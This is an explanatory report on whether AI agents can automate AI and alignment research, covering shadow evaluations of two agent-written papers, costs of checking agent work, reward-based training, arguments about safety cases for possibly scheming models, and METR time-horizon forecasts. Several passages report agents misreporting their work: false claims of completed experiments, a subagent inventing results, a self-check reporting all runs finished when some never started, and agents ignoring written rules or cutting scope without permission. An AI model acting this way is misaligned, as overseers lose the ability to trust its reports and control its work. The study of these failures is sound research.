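A score of 98 leaves almost nothing for later agents to improve. A low score could mean that the questions are broken, so a judge model also had to approve each benchmark's validity and correctness. The second subject was avoiding research ideas that had already failed. Detailed guidance made less difference there, lowering the score from 90.7 to 84.4. The evidence is thin, because each benchmark had ten questions and only one run had no guidance. A stronger model might also need less help.

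## Whole projects: engineering finished, research question unanswered

Chen and colleagues gave their agents a score to raise, but most research projects start with only a question, and the researcher has to decide which experiments would answer it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), a team led by Princeton researchers with co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, tested agents on two projects of this kind in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The agents finished the engineering for both, but the researchers who had set the questions rejected both resulting papers.

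### How a shadow evaluation works

The team calls its method a **shadow evaluation**. An agent gets the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to a conference and count the acceptances, but conference reviewing is noisy. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same set of papers, and the results implied that rerunning the review would reject about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the one that got in.

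Both test papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. Each agent had

- 120 hours, later extended by 24;
- $3,000 of model credits, plus credits for rented GPUs;
- a Linux machine, an email account and the open web;
- subagents, including a reviewer that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form;
- three outside AI reviewing tools.

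The agent could check its remaining time and money at any point. The team intervened three times: to fix a scaffold bug that crashed sessions, to extend the deadline, and to ask for a more readable version of each paper.

### The two questions

The first project, Personas, asked whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into traits, then measure and control those traits through the model's weights. The agent trained copies of a model on text with a particular trait and subtracted the original weights:

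$$\Delta_{\text{formal}} = W_{\text{formal}} - W_{\text{original}}$$

Adding half of $\Delta_{\text{formal}}$ to the original weights should make the model somewhat more formal. If the traits are independent, adding $\Delta_{\text{formal}} + \Delta_{\text{cheerful}}$ should produce a model that is both formal and cheerful. The agent also had to test whether these weight changes affect a behaviour it hadn't trained for. This matters for alignment because a model's persona can influence, for example, how readily it reward hacks.

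The second project concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. Given past patients' records and diagnoses, for example, it can predict diagnoses for new patients without further training. If the new patients differ from the old ones, its accuracy can fall without warning. The agent had to design a way to detect such drops before anyone knows the new patients' true diagnoses. The method also had to ignore harmless changes, such as a measurement in different units, and use a property specific to this type of model.

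The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Both projects are therefore open-ended in Africa's sense, although they contain a lot of specified work.

### The engineering

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, say that the team spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs. Between them, the two agents

- carried out large literature reviews;
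- ran hundreds of experiments, using hundreds of GPU-hours;
- repaired their own computing environment, including four rented GPU machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing;
- repeated a finding on Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and on Llama 3;
- compared a method with a rival on the same training budget, which overturned the Personas paper's main claim;
- sent drafts to reviewing websites and collected the replies by email;
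- typeset complete papers and wrote code to reproduce the results.

The agents overcame every technical obstacle except the scaffold bug. Of the 11 study collaborators who answered a survey question about this beforehand, nine had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, January 2026) had reported that three of four attempts at autonomous research failed during implementation or evaluation. The two studies used different systems and questions, but they suggest that implementation has become much less of an obstacle.

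The agents also caught important mistakes. In five cases, a subagent invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent noticed before the final draft. When a test on a second tabular model seemed to reverse the TabPFN agent's conclusion, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, though one agent saved an access token in its code repository.

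Engineering at an AI company can be harder than this. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures in which agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

### Two rejections

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
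| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

David Africa, who had worked on the original Personas paper, objected that the agent's five main traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) seemed hand-picked. The agent also trained the model on text full of words associated with a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list of them, so a model could score well just by copying the vocabulary. Africa did find one result significant: training a model on the style of misaligned answers didn't make it give seriously misaligned answers.

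The TabPFN agent tested several signals from inside the model, and none beat methods that ignore the model's internals. From this it concluded that no internal signal would help. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original TabPFN paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent proposed a simpler alarm that goes off when the model's average confidence drops too far, say from 90% to 78%. The alarm's AUROC was 0.76 on artificial changes in the data and 0.60 on real ones, not far above chance. Nguyen thought the proposal largely repeated published work.

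The agent also concluded that no alarm can detect a change that affects the correct answers but not the input data. This is true but trivial, because an alarm without the correct answers receives the same data whether or not such a change has happened.

### Five failure modes

**The agents showed poor judgment about what makes a publishable paper.** They abandoned reasonable ideas after tests that were too small to be informative. For example, 20 test cases for each of two alarms are too few to distinguish a real 10-point advantage for one of them from noise. The TabPFN agent used mostly artificial changes in its data and used real ones only in a final set of experiments.

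**Uncreative responses to criticism.** The agents usually responded to criticism of their research design by adding caveats or narrowing the claim. The Personas agent's own reviewer criticized the traits in its final review as "hand-picked" and "the friendliest possible case". A researcher could have started again with a principled set of traits, such as the five that psychologists commonly use. Africa noticed that the agent's remaining hypotheses became less ambitious and less interesting with every idea it rejected.

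**Failure to backtrack.** The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but spent them supporting its negative conclusion. The task may have encouraged this, because the agent had to submit a paper and couldn't report that it had failed.

Both agents showed poor awareness of their resources. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

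**Instruction drift** means that an agent gradually stops following its instructions during a long run. The Personas agent planned to explore approaches for 42 hours but settled on one after five hours. Agents in the pilot runs had committed to an approach too early, so this agent had been told to explore for longer.

The study's co-authors disagree about the causes. For example, some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they got stuck on their first interpretation of the evidence.

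### Written rules that the agents broke

Instruction drift matters most for specified execution, because the agents broke rules that required no scientific judgment.

| Instruction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Keep the paper to nine pages | Both papers ran onto a tenth |
| Keep the abstract within a set length | Both abstracts were too long |
| Use the one paid credit for an AI review | Only one agent used it |
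| Explore for 48 hours before writing | Both agents settled on an approach early |

The page limit is a clearer case than the exploration rule, which allowed an earlier start if a subagent approved it. The pages in a PDF are easy to count, and the agents knew how to edit the text and had time left. NeurIPS would have rejected both papers for their length without reviewing them.

A written instruction therefore doesn't ensure that an agent will follow it. The agents acknowledged the exploration rules early on and later ignored them. Kirgis and colleagues blame this partly on compaction, in which the scaffold summarises earlier work to make room in the model's context. A summary can keep the latest results and lose a rule that won't matter until the end. The scaffold bug may have made this worse, because it forced 14 resets in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost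 some of its context each time.

The agents were much better at fixing problems that stopped their work. They had to repair a crashed GPU machine before the experiment could continue, but a tenth page that exceeds the page limit causes no error. A simple program could count the pages and reject papers that are too long. Chen and colleagues enforced some of their rules similarly, using a monitor that rejected forbidden methods before training began.

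A check that an agent has run all its planned experiments has to be independent of the agent's own work. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) describes a run in which Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of model component at two sizes. The program that launched the experiments included these components at only one size, so four of the planned experiments never started. Fable 5 then used the launcher's list to check whether every run had finished, and the checker reported 41 out of 41 runs complete.

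Lee and colleagues gave nine agents 15 follow-up projects proposed by scientists, most of them from US national laboratories. The instructions stated all the conditions the graders would check, including which records to keep. Even so, 128 of the 135 submissions had missing or inadequate files or records. The researchers also read the logs of 64 runs and found that in 21, the agent had reduced the scope of the work without permission.

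### Objections to the shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a very small sample. They ran the agents five times, including two pilots and one repeat with another model, so the results show that these failures happen but not how often. They also didn't test human researchers under the same conditions. The original authors had worked for months, and a good researcher might also fail to write a publishable paper in six days. However, the agents left much of their budget unused, so a lack of resources doesn't explain their performance well.

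The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Africa wrote in a side comment that the Personas submission "basically misses the point of our paper". Africa also co-wrote the study, which supports the distinction Africa drew in a March note between specified and open-ended work. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. They disclosed this, recruited collaborators with other views, and released the reviews and much of the underlying material so that others could check their interpretation.

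The AI reviews provide some support for the human grades. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same criticisms as the authors. But it judged only bad papers, so it might have rejected good ones too. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, one of the outside tools, was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns against relying on that tool alone.

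A better scaffold might have helped. Before seeing any results, three of the 12 collaborators surveyed said a stronger scaffold could fix a failure of this kind, and eight said it might. A reader commenting on Kapoor and Narayanan's essay argued that budgeting time and deciding when work is good enough depend on the scaffold as well as the model. The team had asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after the pilots, but the model made sweeping changes based on single examples and didn't solve the main problems.

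To test this objection, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent reread its instructions at every turn. If the agent stopped early, the scaffold obtained a new review and restarted it.

The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money testing different hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. It found a dataset with a real change in it, which was a clear improvement, and it reported its negative result honestly. But the experiments were still too small, the paper had no novel contribution, and the draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices.

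The repeat run makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures. It is weaker evidence about instruction drift, because the team does not mention any broken page or time limits in this run. Rereading the instructions may have helped with those rules.

### Newer models

Kirgis and colleagues planned a larger study with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but they don't seem to have published it by early December 2026. Lee and colleagues provide the closest evidence on newer models. Their agents had no time limit and could restart up to five times to improve an unfinished submission. The table gives results for four of the nine agents, each with 15 projects.

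| Agent | Papers with false claims of completed work | Passed every integrity check | Met at least 90% of the scientist's success conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 11 | 4 |

No agent produced a paper that met all of the success conditions, a severe standard because missing one condition is enough to fail. GPT-6 Astra's papers passed 84% of the checks on their content and required files, so its score of zero makes it look further from success than it was. But GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, and may have been lenient towards its own work.

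The newer models were more honest about what they had done and came closer to finishing a project. But Lee and colleagues again saw one of the main failures from the shadow evaluations. In 34 of the 64 runs they examined, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall or carried on instead of fixing it. Running for longer didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 4.8 made many false claims in Lee and colleagues' study, whereas in the shadow evaluations Kirgis and colleagues found none in its final papers. This may be partly because Kirgis and colleagues had specifically told the main agent to double-check its subagents.

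Agents that choose their own questions have a similar problem with originality. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that repeatedly took projects from an initial question to a revised paper. AI reviewers judged the papers good enough or borderline for a workshop but not good enough for a main conference, and rated their novelty low.

Even the models from November 2026 have trouble with some ordinary professional work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

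Results are far better when a difficult question has a checkable answer. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites a test of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem.

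## Why these tasks are automated first

The physics problems that GPT-6 Astra solved had final answers that could be checked against an answer key. The two shadow-evaluation projects had no such key, and the agents answered the research question badly with much of their budget unspent. Africa's five properties are an attempt to explain differences like this, and the table applies them to six kinds of work. The ratings are rough, and the results come from different models and tests, so only the large contrasts between rows mean much.

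| Task | Cheap to check | Clearly specified | Fast feedback | Plenty of training data | Few domains | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementing a paper's method | Partly: the final number is, silent departures aren't | Partly: papers leave things out | Partly: crashes show in minutes, wrong results in hours | Yes | Mostly | Best agents reproduced 41% of papers with code and weights, 27% without weights, 15% without code |
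| Training an SAE on a real model | Partly: the training is, the SAE's value isn't | Yes | Partly | Some | Yes | Agents run the training; new designs showed no clear gain |
| Running a ported benchmark | Partly: the score is, its meaning isn't | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | One command, though people still review the code |
| Proving a lemma by a known route | Yes, in Lean, once somebody has checked the statement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Best system proved 9 of 10 harder lemmas with no route given |
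| Raising a fixed alignment score | Yes | The goal is, the method isn't | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Agents recovered 0.97 of the performance gap, people 0.23 |
| Answering an open research question | No | No | No | Little | No | Reviewers rejected both papers |

### Specification and checking come apart

Most of the properties rise and fall together from row to row, so the table alone can't show which of them matters. Comparisons in which only one property changes can help show this.

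Chanin tested Claude's changes to SAEs in two settings, with equally clear instructions in both. With artificial activations, a quick automatic score showed a large improvement. With real language models, where nobody knows the true features, Chanin couldn't tell whether the changes helped. An agent can follow a complete specification for an SAE trained on a real language model, but checking whether the result is better than the last one is slow and expensive.

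Anthropic's fixed-score experiments had the opposite combination, with an automatic score but no prescribed method. Agents did well there, but worse when researchers prescribed the order of steps or the training method.

A reliable score can replace part of a specification, because the agent can use the score to find the steps by trial and error. Written instructions are less effective as a replacement for a check. For example, the agents in the shadow evaluations exceeded a nine-page limit that no program enforced.

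Specification still matters when the agent can learn little from its score about what went wrong. In the RECLAIM benchmark, Salunkhe and colleagues fixed one target number per paper and used the same grader throughout, yet success fell steeply as agents had less released material to work from, partly because they had more work to do. Stronger agents made more partial progress but didn't complete many more reproductions. Among papers released with code but no trained model, the strongest agent got at least a partial result on 67% and the weakest on 27%, while full reproductions ranged only from 15% to 27%. An agent can get a partial result despite a few wrong guesses about unstated details, but those guesses often prevent an exact match.

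OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on professional tasks such as legal memos and sales forecasts. In one experiment, the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints about where to find data and how to approach the problem. Human experts graded the results, and GPT-5 did worse with the shorter instructions, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

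Some evidence supports the other properties too. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) gave agents an hour to reproduce one figure from a well-known paper, with that figure removed from the PDF. Every agent did worse on newer papers. The researchers suspect that models have read less about recent work, although newer experiments also need more computing power and are harder to scale down. Papers that apply AI to other sciences were generally harder than machine learning papers, possibly because they combine several kinds of expertise.

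These tasks are probably automated first mainly because their results are easy to check. Developers use the checks to train models on a task, and researchers later consider how easy checking is when they decide whether handing over the task is worthwhile.

### Practice with automatic scores

A model can practise any task that a program can score. The method is called **reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards**, and a common version works as follows:

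1. The model attempts the same task several times, perhaps eight.
2. A program runs each attempt and gives it 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure.
3. Training compares each score with the average for the group. It makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.
4. The process repeats with other tasks.

If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25. The passes are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below, so the model can learn from the difference. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, identifies the rarity of successes as the main difficulty of the method. It also warns that automatic rewards usually measure only a narrow notion of quality.

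During training, a model's work can be scored by a program or by a second model trained to predict human preferences. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, recommends programs where they are available because they need almost no compute and give the same score every time. They are also hard to game, provided that passing the check really is the goal. The guide advises making tasks verifiable if possible, and most of its example tasks were included partly because a program can score them. If other developers choose training tasks this way, models will get the most practice at work that programs can score.

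Wei turned this idea into a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most were easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as Wei also observes, benchmarks that are hard to verify are unlikely to become popular, so there are few on which AI could have succeeded or failed.

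Training experiments give more direct evidence. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) trained a model with only 3 billion parameters on 12 machine learning competition tasks, using the score of its code as the reward. After training, it had the best result on 8 of the 12, ahead of much larger models without this training, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. The comparison favoured the small model because its result was the best of 128 attempts, and because the researchers kept only tasks on which it could already produce a valid solution at least once in 128 tries, since it would otherwise have had nothing to learn from.

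Falck and colleagues' experiment doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because its reward came from a judge model. They trained Faraday, an agent with 27 billion parameters, on 242 figure-reproduction tasks. Faraday decides what to do and delegates the coding to GPT-5.5. It beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73% of the machine learning tasks and on 60% of tasks from other sciences that it hadn't trained on. Rewriting GPT-5.5's prompt over 24 rounds hardly narrowed the gap.

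Training therefore doesn't require a program that can mark answers right or wrong. However, the same judge supplied both the training reward and these results, so Faraday may partly have learned to produce what the judge scores highly. On tasks chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed, the judge's rankings correlated at only 0.19 with those of human experts, compared with 0.30 between experts. Unlike the agent, the judge also saw the original figure from the published paper, and new research has no such reference to grade against.

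Slow experiments limit how much an agent can practice, even when the score is reliable. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) points out that the reward for a research agent usually comes from running its solution, so slow runs slow the training. Faraday's training took over 400 updates, each using 80 attempts of up to an hour on a seventh of a GPU. If every attempt had needed a $1,000 comparison of sparse autoencoders on a real model, 400 updates would have cost $32 million.

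### What checking costs

A simple model shows why a researcher might keep a task that an agent could do. The numbers are an illustration. Suppose that doing the task oneself takes $H$ hours. An agent's attempt costs the equivalent of $a$ hours, checking it takes $r$ hours, and it succeeds with probability $p$. The researcher discards failures and tries again. On average this takes $1/p$ attempts, so delegation pays when

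$$\frac{a+r}{p} < H$$

Take an 8-hour task, an agent cost of 0.1 hours and a success rate of 50%.

| Time to check one attempt | Expected cost of delegating | Cost of doing it oneself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | (0.1 + 1) / 0.5 = 2.2 hours | 8 hours |
| 8 hours | (0.1 + 8) / 0.5 = 16.2 hours | 8 hours |

If the agent were free, these figures would fall only to 2 and 16 hours. With the 8-hour check, even an agent that never failed would save no time if the researcher kept checking its work.

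The model may also explain why delegation can begin abruptly. If checking takes an hour, delegating saves time once the success rate passes about 14%. Delegating takes an expected 8.5 hours at a 13% success rate and 7.3 hours at 15%. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model, in which a small change in ability can move a worker from not delegating to delegating with checks, or from delegating with checks to delegating without them.

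Patwardhan and colleagues applied the same formula to real tasks. Professionals estimated that the tasks took them 404 minutes on average, and other experts checked these estimates. Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes, according to the graders' software. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as a person, but delegating to it was only 1.39 times as fast when experts reviewed every attempt and had the model retry the tasks it failed. For the older GPT-4o, which met the required standard only 12.5% of the time, delegating took more than twice as long as doing the work by hand.

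These models are old, and success rates have risen since. But Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that review time alone would limit GPT-5's speed advantage to a factor of 3.6 even if every attempt succeeded. The figures somewhat understate AI's advantage, because they leave out the time people spend reviewing one another's work, and reviewers should get faster with experience.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, sort all work by these two costs. Work that is cheap to automate and affordable to verify falls into a "safe industrial zone", where running a ported benchmark would belong. Work that is cheap to automate but unaffordable to verify falls into a "runaway risk zone". In their model, this second zone grows because the cost of automation keeps falling while verification is limited by the time people have, and competition tempts firms to deploy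 the output unchecked. They also worry that automating junior work removes the practice people need to become expert checkers. In alignment research, that junior work would include many of the tasks in the table. The paper is theoretical and has no measurements to support its forecasts, and proof checkers such as Lean can sometimes make verification much cheaper too.

### Errors that pass the check

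The cost model assumes that checks are perfect. Suppose instead that a check accepts all correct work and catches 90% of errors. With a 50% success rate, 100 attempts contain 50 correct results and 50 wrong ones, of which 5 get through. The share of accepted results that are wrong is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.05}{0.55} \approx 9\%$$

Results that pass the same check are less reliable when the tasks are harder. If agents succeed only 15% of the time, about 36% of the accepted results are wrong. A careless check also makes delegation look faster than it is. Letting those five errors through lowers the time spent per accepted result from 2.2 hours to 2.0, because fewer attempts are rejected.

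The risk of error grows when a project combines several results. If each of ten accepted results independently has a 9% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is about 39%.

People may also check less as they come to trust the agent. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers, so the results don't directly show how people behave. The reviewers compared short briefs with the company filings behind them. When Lijo told a reviewer that the drafting model's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

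Deciding to stop checking altogether takes a lot of evidence. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and missing it wastes 600. Checking is then worthwhile only if the error rate is above $5/(600-10)$, or about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that an agent is below that rate, someone would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors. If a missed error wasted 1,000 hours instead of 10, the threshold would fall to about 0.008%, and the audit would need roughly 36,000 drafts without an error.

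### How sound pieces can make a misleading safety case

Bowkis and colleagues argue in their May 2026 paper that a missed error in alignment research could have far worse consequences than that. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps study the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model isn't scheming. If the probability is high enough, the lab deploys the model, which then helps study its own successor. They argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if the current agents aren't sabotaging anything.

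Researchers can't measure the property they care about, because they can't safely put a powerful model in a position to cause a disaster and see what it does. They use stand-ins, such as honesty tests, probes of the model's activations and experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge how far the results apply to the real situation. An agent can run all these tests correctly without making that judgment any easier. If agents later invent the measures too, a flaw in a measure would affect all the research that optimises it.

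Shared errors are a separate problem because they can make the combined evidence look stronger than it is, even when every study is sound. In the paper's example, an agent writes ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but all ten assume the same theory of how a model's persona shapes its behaviour. If that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten papers fails.

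Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a team starts with a 20% suspicion that the model is scheming. Each paper reports one test, which a harmless model always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5^{10}}{0.2 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.8} \approx 0.02\%$$

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass all ten tests. After ten passes, the probability of scheming is about 2.5%, a hundred times higher. Another thousand papers based on the same theory would only bring it down to about 2.4%.

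Automation could make such dependence more common, since copies of one model share their weights, training data and blind spots. It also produces more papers, which contain more errors in total, and reviewers under pressure may spend less time on each paper. A lab could ask an agent to pick the few papers that matter most, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect the remaining errors to be unusually hard to spot, because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. Current models already misreport their work under pressure. The paper cites OpenAI figures in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29% of samples.

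Science has usually recovered from its mistakes because later experiments exposed them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an ether that carried light waves, until experiments and then relativity ruled it out. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not be able to correct their mistakes this way, since a lab might learn its assessment was wrong only after deploying a dangerous model.

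The paper presents an argument and no new experiments, so it doesn't show how often these failures would happen. Anthropic's August experiment contains a mild example of the measurement problem. For deception, the method with the best benchmark score did no better in Petri audits than one from the middle of the leaderboard.

### Carlsmith's comparison with normal science

The plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise draws partly on work by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is more hopeful about it. In 2025, Carlsmith sorted research by how people can evaluate it. They can judge some research by whether it raises a particular number. In what he calls normal science, such as biology or physics, they also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can test competing interpretations with further experiments. They can evaluate conceptual research,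 such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, only by thinking and arguing about it.

Carlsmith places most experimental alignment work in normal science, where people have a fairly good record of telling good research from bad. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, because they can read and change every part of the model they study and repeat experiments quickly. Companies that want to automate biology or AI development will also face many of the same problems in evaluating research, so they have a commercial reason to solve them.

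Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual alignment research, but he thinks automated experiments could help there too. For instance, researchers could plant errors in philosophical arguments and measure which methods of supervision catch them. They could also train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones that people can still check, and use the results to predict how it will do on problems people can't check.

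One critic objected to this view because experiments don't always reveal what they are measuring. The critic's example was two published figures for how quickly nerve cells reabsorb a chemical messenger, roughly 1 and 10 milliseconds. Both measurements may be repeatable, but the critic thinks one rests on a false assumption and measures something else. Repeating either experiment wouldn't expose the mistake. Carlsmith replied that noticing the mistake takes conceptual thinking, but that once somebody has proposed the explanation, others can probably test it.

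### Where the two sides disagree

Carlsmith, like Bowkis and colleagues, considers coding and well-defined experiments easier to automate than judgments about what the results mean. Carlsmith also accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual and that mistakes in alignment may be harder to recover from than mistakes elsewhere. Their remaining difference is partly one of scope. Carlsmith's immediate goal is AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, whereas Bowkis and colleagues follow the chain of successors to superintelligence.

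The main dispute is whether people can reliably judge the next model from many experimental results. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can handle the conceptual part of this judgment for the first expert-level systems, with the support of a great deal of ordinary experimental work. He compares it with rocket engineering, where engineers use a rich understanding built on tests to predict cases they haven't tried. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgment is systematically unreliable here, and that neither more experiments nor training on human feedback would fix it.

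They also differ on how far separate pieces of evidence can support one another. Africa reports Carlsmith's view that people could verify a safety case reasonably well through independent lines of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that such lines would be independent if the same agents produced them. Africa adds that Carlsmith's approach may work only if a superintelligence can be aligned using arguments that people can follow.

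Parts of this dispute can be tested by experiment. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team uses its own agents to look for them. A low detection rate would strongly support their concern, but a high rate would be less conclusive because the test would include only the kinds of error that someone had thought to plant.

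## Forecasts and how far automation has gone

### What researchers expected in 2024

Before agents could do much research, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D* about which parts of their work AI would take over. All eight expected automation over the next five years to centre on implementation, such as coding and debugging. They didn't expect AI to come up with hypotheses or interpret results in that time.

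Owen sorted the tasks by how easy participants thought they would be to automate. Writing prototype code, debugging and monitoring training runs were at the easy end, and choosing a research direction and analysing results were at the hard end. Participants were unsure about performance engineering (making a program use less time or memory).

The participants disagreed much more about speed. Two thought that by 2029 agents would write code and run experiments by themselves from a plain-language description, which could cover half or more of their own work. Two others expected only better coding assistants, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The remaining four were in between.

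### Africa's forecast and the time horizon

In March 2026, Africa forecast near-full automation of most specified alignment work within 6 to 12 months, or between mid-September 2026 and mid-March 2027. The forecast relied on reports from the labs, progress in mathematics and the impressions of Africa's own team. It also used the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. This measurement can be projected forward.

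A model's **time horizon** is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group measures it:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an estimate.
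2. The model attempts every task several times. Reviewers look for reward hacking and correct the scores.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the length of the task.

The curve can be written as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the length of the task and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon.

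For Claude Opus 4.6, $h$ is about 12 hours and $\beta$ is roughly 0.6. These values give it a 66% chance of success on a 4-hour task and an 80% chance on a task of a little over an hour. In a technical note, METR (2026) warns that this kind of curve tends to underestimate the 80% horizon, and that reasonable alternatives could give one up to twice as long. Even so, a team that needs an agent to succeed four times out of five can only hand over tasks much shorter than 12 hours.

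The horizon measures difficulty and not how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### The extrapolation, recalculated

Africa started from a horizon of 14.5 hours and considered three doubling times: 90 days, 129 days (the recent trend) and 210 days (the older one). After $d$ days, a horizon that doubles every $D$ days is

$$14.5 \times 2^{d/D} \text{ hours}$$

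Counting from the date of Africa's note, 14 March 2026, gives these results:

| Doubling time | 1 October 2026 | In 24-hour days | In 8-hour days | 1 April 2027 | In 24-hour days | In 8-hour days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 68 hours | 2.8 | 8.5 | 277 hours | 11.5 | 35 |
| 129 days | 43 hours | 1.8 | 5.3 | 114 hours | 4.7 | 14 |
| 210 days | 28 hours | 1.2 | 3.5 | 51 hours | 2.1 | 6.4 |

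For the middle case, Africa gave horizons of about 2 days in October and 4 to 5 days in April. Those numbers match the columns for 24-hour days. But METR counts working time, so a 43-hour task takes a person more than five ordinary working days.

The mistake makes the forecast look slower than its assumptions imply. Africa expected agents to manage tasks of about a week by mid-2027. In the middle case, the horizon reaches 168 hours, or seven full days, in June 2027. It reaches a 40-hour working week nine months earlier, in September 2026.

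Africa's figures for the fastest case, 4 days in October and 15 to 18 in April, are higher than those in the table even in 24-hour days. Part of the difference may come from the choice of date, since the 68 hours would have grown to 86 by the end of October.

The starting point of 14.5 hours was also out of date. METR had corrected an error in its curve fitting on 3 March, which lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 11 hours 59 minutes, though Africa did mention that a colleague thought 14.5 hours was too high. Starting from 12 hours delays every milestone in the middle case by only about 35 days, so the outdated figure matters much less than the conversion into days.

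### METR's latest estimates

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or over fifteen months of progress at 129 days per doubling. The uncertainty about this one existing model is therefore larger than the gap between Africa's three cases in October.

In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. All three of Africa's October figures are above that limit, so those tasks couldn't have shown which was closest.

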